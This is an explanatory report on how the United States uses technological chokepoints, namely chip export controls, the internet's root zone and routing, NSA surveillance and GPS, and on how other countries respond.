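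TSMC is a Taiwanese company and made Huawei's chips in Taiwan, but breaking the US rule was clearly a bigger risk for it than losing Huawei. It could not run its factories for long without American machines, parts and software, and its largest customers, such as Apple, are American. BIS can deny a foreign company all goods subject to the EAR. It did this to ZTE in April 2018, and ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. To get its supplies back, ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board.

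The civil fine for breaking the rule can reach twice the value of the sale, and a deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for supplying Huawei with drives that BIS considered direct products of American technology. Its two main competitors had stopped selling to Huawei when the rule changed.

Banks add to the pressure to comply. The EAR forbid anyone to finance or service an item knowing that its supplier broke the rules, and in October 2024 BIS told banks to check their customers for signs of this. Most large banks need access to dollars, so they have reason to drop a client that might put that access at risk. The new controls on AI data centres also give lenders reason to be careful. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) advises them that a missing licence could hurt a project's revenue and the value of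 its collateral, and suggests writing protections into the loan. A company in Malaysia or Brazil may therefore have to comply with American export law to borrow money, even if it has never dealt with BIS.

### From one company to whole countries

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, BIS wrote one version of the FDPR for all of Russia and another for its military. It exempted goods from countries that adopted similar controls, including the EU members, Britain and Japan. South Korea was not on the first list, but it announced its own controls and got an exemption about a week later. The exemptions let allied governments handle the licensing themselves, but only if they restricted much the same exports as the United States.

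The next expansion targeted a type of technology. On October 7, 2022, BIS introduced controls on advanced computing chips, the computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). A new FDPR applied to such chips bound for China, whichever company was buying them. A year later BIS extended the rule to some 40 other countries and to the foreign branches of Chinese companies.

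In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the rule to foreign chipmaking tools. A tool could now fall under it just by containing a chip from a factory with American equipment, as almost any modern machine does. Japan and the Netherlands were exempt, which left ASML under Dutch licensing, but South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not. Holland & Knight (2024) noted that the same package clarified the controls on software keys. Customers need these codes to use a program or machine, so withholding one can stop a product they already have from working.

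BIS can also loosen the controls at will. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse licences to export certain chips to China with case-by-case review. Buyers now find it harder to predict decisions, which depend more on what American officials want at the time.

### The affiliates rule

Companies on the Entity List could often avoid its restrictions by buying through unlisted subsidiaries. On September 30, 2025, BIS published a rule to stop this. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the restrictions would automatically apply to any foreign company owned 50% or more, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. BIS would add those parties' stakes together, so a company would be covered if one listed shareholder held 30% and another held 20%. Suppliers worldwide would have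 to trace who owned their customers.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks before the United States suspended it for a year, starting November 10, 2025, under a trade truce with China known as the Busan Agreement. In return, China suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

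The rule did not return when the year ended. The two governments had agreed in September 2026 to extend the truce to January 10, 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). On November 9, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to the same date. The text is unchanged, and the rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again.

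The suspension is the clearest case of a foreign government getting the United States to hold back one of these controls. China did it by bargaining with a chokepoint of its own, which few other states have. Even so, it got only a two-month extension the second time.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

From October 2023, suppliers needed a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in China. Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips in other people's data centres. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, all fairly small economies, then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

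The Biden administration responded with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required a licence for advanced AI chips going to almost any country. Eighteen close partners would have been largely free of limits. China, Russia and other embargoed countries would have remained shut out. Most other states would each have had a quota through 2027 of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, and trusted companies would have had ways to obtain more. The rule also covered the trained parameters of some advanced AI models. Chip companies and partner governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

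BIS formally repealed it on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also introduced its replacement. The repeal ended the national quotas and the worldwide licence requirement, but the FDPR for advanced computing still applies to every destination, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. A chip made in Taiwan for a customer in Brazil can therefore be subject to the EAR even if it does not currently need a licence, and BIS can later require one without first claiming jurisdiction.

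The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives companies from certain countries access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". The countries are Macau and 22 under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The aggregate is a simple sum over the chips, according to National Law Review and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit, as do 223 of the newer and faster B300s. Only the capacity that the restricted customers can use counts. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese companies without exceeding the limit, but renting those companies another 100 at a connected site would exceed it, because the rule treats linked data centres as one.

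A seller has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre does not provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use. The duty continues after delivery, so an operator in Johor that starts renting more capacity to a Chinese company may need an American licence for chips it already owns. Operators that were above the threshold when the rule took effect have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as the software that picks videos for a social media feed.

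The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are too likely to pass them on. This brings the number of countries with such a requirement to about 45, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). American companies in the five new countries are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore stock a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. The rule is already in force, but the five countries can send comments to BIS until January 19.

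It is uncertain how much this will slow Chinese AI. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI computing and a third of what it could use to train its most advanced models, equal to some 1.2 million H100s. In its model, every ten percentage points of rented computing that the rule stops would delay China's supply for such training by slightly over a month by the end of 2028, so the six-month delay in the title would require stopping about half of the rentals. ChinaTalk calls its estimates of rented computing illustrative and doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. A broad reading of the exception for recommendation systems could exempt a lot of capacity, because the largest customer at two of the main sites in Malaysia is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Chinese companies are also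 still allowed to rent chips inside the United States.

American lawyers question whether BIS had the power to issue all of the rule. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now also claims that its 2023 rule always covered data centres whose main user was Chinese, and it urges companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable. A data centre operator that relied on the older advice could win in an American court, but it would risk losing its chip supply while it waited for a ruling.

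### The argument over jurisdiction

International law normally lets a state make rules for its own territory, citizens and companies. In narrower circumstances, it also allows rules on conduct abroad that has serious effects at home or threatens the state's security. When a Taiwanese manufacturer sells a chip to a Chinese buyer, neither party is American and the sale takes place outside the United States. Critics of the FDPR argue that goods and technology have no nationality, and that a foreign factory's use of an American machine does not bring everything the factory makes under American law.

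European governments made this objection in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop their companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The European Community protested that the ban violated international law. A court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver its goods anyway, because it found no basis in international law for applying the ban to the sale. The United States lifted the sanctions that November.

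The United States answers that its controls follow items and do not govern foreigners as such, and that companies buying American technology accept the conditions attached to it and can buy elsewhere if they object. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises BIS to regulate reexports of "items subject to U.S. jurisdiction", but those words do not settle how far that jurisdiction extends. The United States also insists that it alone can judge what its security requires, a position it took when China challenged the chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022.

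The consent argument is reasonable for a foundry that buys an American machine today. It is much weaker for TSMC in 2020, which had bought its machines under narrower rules and could not have equipped an advanced factory without American ones. The security argument is stronger for chips used in weapons research than for chips used in televisions.

The legal dispute has made little difference to what companies do. In 1982 European governments ordered or encouraged their companies to defy Washington, and the American position became hard to sustain. In 2020 Taiwan, which relies on the United States for its defence, gave its companies no such orders or encouragement. China has since adopted a similar rule for rare earths, so the United States may now find it harder to be the only country that claims control over what others make from its exports.

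### Evasion and doing without American parts

Much of the evasion involves hiding the real customer. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B processor and found a chip made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. TSMC matched the chip to an order from Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei. The stricter checks on foundries followed a few months later.

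Finished AI chips also reach China through middlemen. US authorities are criminally investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTalk. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the black-market price of a rack of B300s had reached $2.8 million shortly before the new rule. The rule may have added to the supply. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that one dealer told the South China Morning Post the rule had set off a surge in B300 sales, and that a vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold to Russians and Iranians. Smuggling at such prices suggests that the controls make advanced chips scarce and expensive in China but do not keep them out.

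The lawful way to escape these controls is to stop using American technology. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2023 that the company had replaced more than 13,000 components in three years and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards. A product with no American parts passes the 25% content test, but the FDPR still applies if the factory uses American machines. The rule therefore gives China a reason to replace the whole production line. Most other countries have no chip industry that could attempt this.

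Buying Chinese chips instead also carries legal risk. SMIC's factories contain American equipment, so chips it makes for Huawei can fall under the FDPR even if they never leave China. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei had probably broken US export rules in producing its Ascend processors, and that companies using them anywhere in the world risked penalties. A Malaysian company that fails to get a licence for Nvidia chips and buys Huawei's instead could therefore still be penalised by BIS.

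## Internet names, addresses and routes

Until 2016 the US Commerce Department had to approve every change to the list at the top of the internet's naming system, including changes to other countries' domains. It gave up that power, but the two organisations that maintain the list are still American. Whether the United States could take a country off the internet depends on two separate systems, one for looking up names and one for passing traffic between networks.

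### From a name to a machine

Every device on the internet has a numerical IP address, such as 100.200.123.234. People prefer names, and the domain name system (DNS) translates them into addresses. Judge Henderson (2016), in *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran*, explained the steps for a US appeals court. Suppose someone in Brazil opens hospital.ee, a site under Estonia's country domain, .ee:

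1. The device asks a resolver, a server that usually belongs to the user's internet provider. If the resolver has looked up the site recently, it answers from its stored records, or cache, and the lookup ends.
2. If the resolver does not know where to find .ee either, it asks a root server, which replies with the addresses of the servers for .ee.
3. The resolver asks one of these, which an Estonian foundation runs, and gets the addresses of the servers for hospital.ee.
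4. One of those servers supplies the site's IP address, and the device connects to it.

The root servers answer queries using a small file, the root zone, which lists every top-level domain, such as .com or .ee. If a top-level domain is missing from the file, ordinary users cannot find any site under it. Henderson quotes the legal scholar Michael Froomkin, who called the root servers "a critical Internet chokepoint".

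The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California, decides what goes into the file. Verisign, an American company, edits it, signs it cryptographically and publishes it at least once a day. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers, lettered A to M. On the list in *Root DNS Servers*, nine of the 12 are in the United States and run ten of the 13 servers. They include NASA, the Defense Department and an Army laboratory. The other three are Netnod in Stockholm, RIPE NCC in Amsterdam and the WIDE Project in Tokyo. Each server is a group of machines in many places that share an address. In March 2026 there were 2,016 of these sites worldwide.

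A local organisation normally runs each country domain. ICANN checks that a proposed manager is competent, that the country's government does not object and, usually, that the manager is based in the country.

### How networks find each other

An address is useful only if traffic can reach it. The internet consists of more than 70,000 independent networks, and each one uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver to. If a university in Nairobi announces its block to a Kenyan carrier, the carrier adds its own network number to the announcement and passes it on. A network in Canada may eventually receive announcements of two paths to Nairobi. It chooses between them by its own rules, usually preferring the cheaper partner and then the shorter path.

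No central authority approves the routes that networks announce to each other. In February 2008, Pakistan's national telecoms company tried to block YouTube within the country by announcing some of YouTube's addresses as its own. Carriers abroad accepted the announcement, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours.

Five regional registries record who holds which addresses. RIPE NCC, which also runs a root server, covers Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, including both Russia and Ukraine. For a long time its records had no direct effect on traffic, but a newer security system, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), links them to routing. The holder of a block of addresses gets a certificate from its registry and uses it to sign a statement naming the network that may announce the block. Other networks check each announcement against these statements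 and class it as valid, invalid or unknown. Many now drop the invalid ones.

RPKI therefore protects against mistakes like Pakistan's, but it also gives the registries some power over routes. If RIPE NCC cancelled a Russian operator's certificates, the operator's routes would change from valid to unknown, and most networks would still accept them. If it instead signed a statement assigning the addresses to someone else, the real routes would become invalid, and every network that drops invalid routes would stop using them. According to the root server operators' *2026 External Diversity Report* (2026), they hold addresses from four of the five registries to avoid relying on one for RPKI.

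### The American veto and its end

In the 1990s Jon Postel, an engineer in California, managed the root list under US government contracts. He, the Internet Society and a United Nations agency planned to move responsibility for it to a global institution. In January 1998 he persuaded eight root server operators to copy the list from his computer instead of the official one. He soon reversed the change under pressure from the White House. According to Farrell and Newman, the US government threatened him with criminal sanctions if he refused. The operators had nonetheless shown that they could switch to a different root by agreeing to do so.

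Later that year the United States gave the task to ICANN, under a contract with the Commerce Department. To change the manager of a country domain, ICANN made a recommendation, the department authorised it and Verisign entered the change in the file. The US government told Henderson's court that its role was "largely symbolic", a check that ICANN had followed its procedures. Farrell and Newman say the department's veto was mainly meant to stop other states or international organisations from taking ICANN away from the private sector. But the United States could influence ICANN without formally using the veto. In 2005, after American conservative groups complained, the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay .xxx, a domain for pornography, and ICANN did not approve it until 2011.

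Other governments disliked the arrangement. In 2005 the EU seemed ready to join non-democratic states in moving authority over names to an international organisation, which the United States strongly resisted. The veto became much harder to defend after 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how extensively the United States spied on internet traffic. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role, provided that no government or intergovernmental body replaced it.

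ICANN and Verisign signed their own contract on September 28, 2016. According to ICANN's *Root Zone Maintainer Agreement (RZMA)*, internet users, companies and other groups in ICANN's community can require ICANN to choose a different root zone maintainer after three years. The Commerce Department's contract with ICANN expired on October 1, a day after a federal judge refused to let four US states block the handover. Republicans such as Senator Ted Cruz complained that the United States was giving away the internet. Governments now advise ICANN through a committee where the United States has one of roughly 180 seats.

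### What American law still reaches

ICANN's *First Amendment to the Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* (2024) describes the two parties as a California non-profit and a Delaware corporation. American courts can give orders to both, and Congress could bind them by law. The master keys for signing the root zone are also in the United States, at one site in California and another in Virginia.

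Sanctions law is probably the easiest way for a US president to disrupt a country's internet domain. ICANN needs a licence from the Treasury to provide services to people or organisations under sanctions. It has obtained such licences in the past but says it has no duty to apply for them. If the Treasury sanctioned the manager of a country domain, ICANN might be unable to record the addresses of the manager's new servers. The domain would stay in the root, but it could stop working properly as the manager replaced equipment.

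Private claimants have tried to take country domains through American courts. Victims of terrorist attacks and their families had won judgments totaling about $1.8 billion against Iran, Syria and North Korea. In 2014 they served writs on ICANN for the three countries' domains and IP addresses. They wanted the right to run Iran's domain, .ir, so that they could "sell or license" it, according to the filing quoted in the Internet Commerce Association's *Court of Appeals Avoids “Doomsday Effect” in Iran ccTLD Decision*. A district court refused because country domains were not property that creditors could seize under local law.

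The appeals court also refused to allow the seizure in August 2016, but for a different reason. The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, points out that the judges assumed without deciding that the domains were property and that the three states had some ownership interest in them. They ruled for ICANN because a seizure would harm too many others, including ICANN and everyone with a site under .ir. The US government supported ICANN. It argued that the naming system should be free from any government's control, and that changing the root on a court's orders could make users abroad abandon ICANN for good.

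The ruling protects .ir only because of the court's judgment about harm to third parties, so it does not make country domains exempt from American law. Judges might give that harm less weight in a case brought by the US government on security grounds.

The United States has much firmer control over .com, which Verisign runs. The Commerce Department still has an agreement with Verisign that regulates .com, including its prices, although the agreement no longer covers the root. To seize a .com name, American prosecutors get a warrant from a judge and serve it on Verisign in Virginia. Verisign changes the record, and visitors soon see a government notice instead of the site. Prosecutors can do this wherever the owner lives and whichever company sold the name. In 2012 they seized bodog.com, the address of a gambling site, although its owner had registered the name through a Canadian company.

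In June 2021 the Justice Department seized 33 sites belonging to an Iranian state media organisation and three belonging to an Iraqi militia. They included the .com address of Press TV, Iran's English-language news channel. The department's legal ground was that the Iranian organisation had used American domain names without a Treasury licence. Press TV was publishing again within hours under .ir, but it lost links, search rankings and probably some of its audience.

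A foreign owner can contest an American seizure of its domain name, but only in an American court. In January 2011, prosecutors seized the names of Rojadirecta, a Spanish site with links to sports broadcasts, even though Spanish courts had found the site lawful. They returned the names 19 months later, when they dropped the case. The sensible protection for a company is to use a domain whose registry is in its own country. Courts in other countries also give orders to registries and to the companies that sell names. ICANN's chief executive wrote in *India DNS Ruling* (Lindqvist, 2026) that he was still assessing how an order from the High Court of Delhi would affect companies with ICANN contracts.

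### Ukraine's request to cut off Russia

On February 28, 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, ICANN received a letter from Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's deputy prime minister. Writing for the Ministry of Digital Transformation, he asked ICANN to revoke, permanently or temporarily, the domains .ru, .рф (its Cyrillic counterpart) and .su (which dates from the Soviet Union). He also asked it to help revoke the security certificates of sites under those domains and to shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. In a separate request, he asked RIPE NCC to withdraw its Russian members' right to use their IP addresses. He argued that these steps would stop propaganda and lead users to reliable information elsewhere.

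Göran Marby, then ICANN's chief executive, refused on March 2. He replied that ICANN acts on a country domain when authorised people in that country ask it to, and that its policies do not let it disconnect one country at another's request. He said doing so would permanently damage trust in the system. He added that other companies issue the certificates and independent operators run the root servers.

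His answer about the root servers was incomplete. IANA's *Root Name Servers* lists the address that Fedorov gave for them, 199.7.83.42, as belonging to the root server that ICANN itself runs. An engineer on the mailing list of NANOG, a group of North American network operators, thought ICANN could have shut down the machines at that address on its own authority. He expected this would only slow some lookups slightly, because Russian resolvers would query other root servers.

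ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) provides for "revocation", which removes a country domain's manager but not the domain itself. The Soviet domain, .su, is a special case because its country no longer exists. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* noted that nothing in Marby's letter would stop ICANN from retiring .su later under its ordinary policies.

On March 10, 2022, RIPE NCC refused Ukraine's request to withdraw Russian internet addresses. In RIPE NCC's *Official Request from Ukrainian Government to Help Stop Russian War* (2022), its managing director, Hans Petter Holen, wrote that it had no mandate to do so and had to follow Dutch law and its members' policies. He also doubted that withdrawing the addresses would work. Network operators decide for themselves how to route traffic, so removing Russian entries would probably not disrupt connections immediately.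 It would also make it harder for operators elsewhere to identify where traffic came from and block it, a serious drawback for Ukraine, which was under cyberattack.

Neutrality has also had drawbacks for Ukraine. In *Weaponization of stolen IP addresses*, Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform, accuses RIPE NCC of continuing to serve the occupation authorities in violation of EU sanctions. The agency says Russian companies took over addresses from Ukrainian providers in the occupied territories.

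Private carriers did more than either institution. Cogent, an American company that carries traffic between countries and runs a root server, began disconnecting its Russian customers on March 4. It cited sanctions and security, and its chief executive said he did not want Russia to use Cogent's network for cyberattacks. Lumen, another large American carrier, announced its withdrawal a few days later. Their customers included Rostelecom, Russia's largest internet provider. The London Internet Exchange, where networks meet to swap traffic, suspended Rostelecom and the mobile operator MegaFon the same month.

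Russia stayed online as its operators moved traffic to their remaining foreign carriers, which left them with fewer spare routes and, in places, slower connections. No US order had required Cogent or Lumen to leave. In April the Treasury exempted most internet communications, including web hosting and domain name registration, from its Russia sanctions because the Biden administration wanted Russians to be able to read foreign news.

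A country with many neighbours and carriers is hard to isolate in this way, but small states are more exposed. Tonga lost most of its connection to the world for about five weeks in 2022, when a volcanic eruption broke its only international cable. A carrier that supplied the only link to such a state could do the same damage by ending a contract.

### Watching the traffic

In 2019 Farrell and Newman found that the United States could use the internet to gather information on others (the panopticon effect) but lacked the domestic institutions to cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). About 300 undersea cables carried 97% of internet traffic between continents, and many of them landed in the United States or Britain. A few American companies, subject to US law, held most of the world's email and social media. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, called this "a home game for us".

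Snowden's documents described two main ways the NSA collected internet communications. Under PRISM, it obtained the communications of foreigners from companies such as Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple, which were legally required to comply. Under "upstream" collection, carriers such as AT&T helped it copy traffic from the cables and switches of the internet's backbone. According to a secret 2011 court ruling, which the US government released after the leaks, the NSA collected more than 250 million internet communications a year through the two methods, about 91% of them through PRISM. The documents also showed that the NSA and its British counterpart had tapped the private links between Google's data centres abroad without the company's knowledge.

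The target of such surveillance usually cannot detect it, let alone contest it. After the leaks, Congress partly limited the government's access to Americans' data, while foreigners' main new protection was a presidential directive, which a later president can withdraw. European governments protested, but they also relied on the NSA for intelligence about threats they faced.

This half of the finding probably still holds in 2026, though the method has changed. Google and others began encrypting the links between their data centres after 2013, and nearly all web traffic is now encrypted. Someone who taps a cable can often see which machines are communicating, but can read much less of what they send. Companies that hold readable copies have therefore become more important to the NSA. The law behind PRISM expires unless Congress renews it, as it did in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal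 also widened the range of companies that must help. If the law lapsed, the NSA could still intercept foreign communications abroad under a separate presidential order.

The second half needs more revision. It already did not hold for .com in 2019, because prosecutors had been seizing .com sites for years. Since then the United States has also built institutions for excluding foreign companies from its own networks. A May 2019 executive order let the Commerce Department ban technology from foreign adversaries, and the department used this power against the Russian security company Kaspersky in 2024. In 2021 the Federal Communications Commission revoked China Telecom's licence to operate in the United States, and in 2025 it tightened its rules against Chinese involvement in undersea cables.

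These powers keep foreign companies out of the American network, but they do not let an agency order the rest of the world to stop carrying a country's traffic. No office plays the role for internet routes that the Treasury plays for payments. Farrell and Newman's claim still holds for cutting off whole states, but no longer for particular sites and companies.

They also found that the United States mostly did not want to use such power, because an open internet served its companies and its diplomacy. In 2009, an American official asked Twitter to delay maintenance during protests in Iran. The request caused controversy, and the government did not publicly repeat it. That restraint now seems less likely to last. In January 2026, the Trump administration announced that it would leave the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that the United States helped found in 2011 to defend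 internet freedom. A president who wanted to remove a country from the root would still need legal authority and have to defend its use in court, but might worry less about the precedent.

### If a country disappeared from the root

If an American order made ICANN and Verisign delete .ru from the root zone, the root servers would load the new zone file automatically, usually within hours. Most users would notice nothing at first, because resolvers can keep the old record in their caches for up to 48 hours. If resolvers had last renewed the record at evenly spread times, a quarter would have lost .ru after 12 hours, half after 24 and all after 48. Many resolvers discard records sooner, so the loss would be faster. A few popular sites would stay reachable longer where resolvers had stored their addresses separately.

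By the third day, most people outside Russia could not open Russian sites by name or send email to Russian addresses. Connections that do not use Russia's domain would still work, because BGP would still carry traffic to Russia's IP addresses. The Russian government could also move its sites to another domain. Press TV made the opposite move, from .com to Iran's .ir domain.

Russians themselves would probably lose less. A 2019 law required Russia to build a national naming system, and Russian providers have had to connect to it since 2021. The NANOG engineer also thought it highly likely that Russia had its own equivalents of the root servers. In a country without such a system, an internet provider could configure its resolver, in a few lines, to find the national domain without querying the root. Users who rely on public resolvers run by American companies such as Google would need those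 companies to do the same, and an American order might forbid it.

Some resolver operators also keep a full local copy of the root zone. If the copy updates automatically, it will lose the deleted domain too. An operator could stop the updates, but the copy's signatures expire after about two weeks. Resolvers that check signatures would then reject parts of it unless someone re-signed it with a key they trusted. CircleID's *ICANN Gets the Root Zone Too* explains that anyone who publishes a competing root needs new keys and must persuade people to use them.

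Many governments might be willing to order their internet providers to use a different root. China, India or Brazil, for example, could reasonably fear that their own domains would be removed next. A rival root could copy ICANN's whole list and add .ru back, which would at first get round the network effects that usually protect a hub. Its users would still reach every site they could reach before, as well as Russian sites. Problems would start later, when the two roots assigned the same new domain to different operators and a name led to different places in different countries.

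The DNS root zone is easier to replace than SWIFT, because a rival payment network has to sign up thousands of banks before it is useful. The root zone is a short public file, and its authority comes from resolver operators everywhere habitually using the same one. The United States could probably delete a country from it once, but doing so would drive many other countries to a root it does not control. This makes the threat hard to believe in an ordinary dispute, although a government at war might care less about that consequence.

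## GPS and the rival satellite navigation systems

The US Space Force runs about 30 Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites, which broadcast the same open signal to everyone in view. GPS has no list of users, so an American order could not remove one country from it in the way it could remove one from the internet's root zone. The US government can degrade the signal or switch it off, and through most of the 1990s and 2000s other countries had no good replacement.

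### How a receiver finds its position and the time

Each satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts its position and the time of sending. The signal travels at the speed of light, so a receiver can work out its distance from the satellite by measuring the delay. From a satellite directly overhead, about 20,200 km up, the delay is about 0.067 seconds.

Distances to three satellites would be enough to fix a position if the receiver had a perfect clock. Most receivers have cheap ones, and a clock error of one microsecond (a millionth of a second) puts every distance out by 300 metres. The receiver therefore uses at least four satellites and solves one equation for each:

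dᵢ = √((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + c × b

Here dᵢ is the measured distance to satellite i, (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is that satellite's position and c is the speed of light. The four unknowns are the receiver's coordinates (x, y, z) and its clock error b.

Solving for b also gives the receiver the time to within a small fraction of a microsecond. Many organisations use GPS only as a clock. Grid operators measure the alternating current at distant points at the same instant to spot instability. At 50 cycles a second, a clock error of 30 microseconds shifts the measured phase angle by about half a degree. Phone masts that take turns sending and receiving on one frequency have to stay within about 1.5 microseconds of a common clock, or they interfere with each other. EU rules require high-speed traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of the official time, so that regulators can reconstruct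 the order of trades.

A GPS receiver sends nothing back to the satellites, so the United States cannot use them to tell who is using the open signal or refuse it to one user. A phone may report its location to an app or a mobile carrier, but it does so over other networks. The United States also cannot switch off the signal for a single country, because each satellite is visible from more than a third of the Earth's surface.

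### What the United States can do to the signal

Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, under a policy called Selective Availability. The satellites varied the timing of their signals slightly and could also broadcast false positions for themselves. Military receivers had keys that removed the errors, but civilian receivers could be wrong by up to 100 metres, enough to put a ship on the wrong side of a channel. The errors would not have disturbed a power grid, because the time was still accurate to about a third of a microsecond.

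The policy also caused problems for the United States. During the 1990–91 Gulf War, the United States turned the errors off because its troops had too few military receivers and were using civilian ones. Civilians also corrected the errors with differential GPS, in which a station at a known position measures the error and broadcasts a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran a network of these stations, removing errors that another part of the government had added.

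Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, announced that the United States would stop degrading GPS signals at midnight on May 1, letting civilians find their position up to ten times more accurately. Nobody needed a new receiver. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reports a horizontal error of 2.8 metres for one test receiver over the first few hours.

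The US government's *Frequently Asked Questions* on GPS states that the government has no intent to use Selective Availability again, but that promise alone did not remove its ability to do so. In September 2007, President George W. Bush ordered the next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the feature, according to the trade magazine Inside GNSS. Another government page, *Selective Availability*, states that this made the 2000 decision to stop using the feature permanent. However, some older satellites are still in service, and the United States could still shut down the civilian signal altogether.

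The military worked on denying GPS within a region instead of degrading it worldwide. GPS signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground, so a modest transmitter on the same frequency can drown them out over a wide area. On March 21, 2003, the day after the invasion of Iraq began, the United States announced in *Special Notices Regarding GPS Selective Availability* that it could prevent hostile use of GPS in a war zone without disrupting civilian use elsewhere. Russia and others also jam GPS, since jamming does not require owning the satellites.

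Owning the satellites lets the United States reserve a signal for its own forces and its allies. The newest encrypted signal, M-code, puts most of its power at the edges of the frequency band, away from the open signal, so American forces can jam the open signal and keep navigating. Allied forces need American keys to use M-code, and the keys have to be renewed, so the United States can exclude a particular user from M-code.

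### Did the United States deny GPS to India and China?

According to a popular story in India, the United States cut the country off from GPS in 1999, while Indian troops were driving Pakistani soldiers from the mountains above Kargil in Kashmir. Accounts differ on what the United States refused to provide. EurAsian Times' *Backstabbed During Pakistan War, India ‘Ditches’ US GPS* claims it denied India access to GPS itself. According to ThePrint's *India’s NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years*, India wanted GPS to reveal where the Pakistani army was. GPS cannot do this, because a receiver finds only its own position. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* mentions only "vital satellite information" and cites a Times of India article from April 2014, 15 years after the war.

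India's air force used GPS during the fighting. According to Air Marshal Patney, who headed the command that ran the air campaign, only one of his squadrons had GPS at the start, so the air force bought hand-held receivers on the open market and fitted them in its aircraft (quoted in Lambeth, *Airpower at 18,000’*, 2012). Pilots flew towards a target's known coordinates and dropped their bombs at a set distance from it, out of reach of shoulder-fired missiles. Pakistan's director of air operations also described GPS-assisted bombing by Indian MiGs.

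In 1999 the United States was still deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal, a policy called Selective Availability, so civilian receivers could be wrong by up to 100 metres. India may have asked for something better, such as the military signal or satellite photographs, and been refused. Lele (2016), answering a question for an Indian defence institute, found no official information in open sources about any American denial. On this evidence, India kept access to the same degraded signal as every other civilian user.

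In March 1996, China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan shortly before the island's first democratic presidential election. Chan, in *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, quotes an unnamed retired military official who said that China fired three missiles towards waters off Keelung, a port in northern Taiwan. He said the first hit its target but the army lost track of the other two, and he blamed the United States for denying China GPS.

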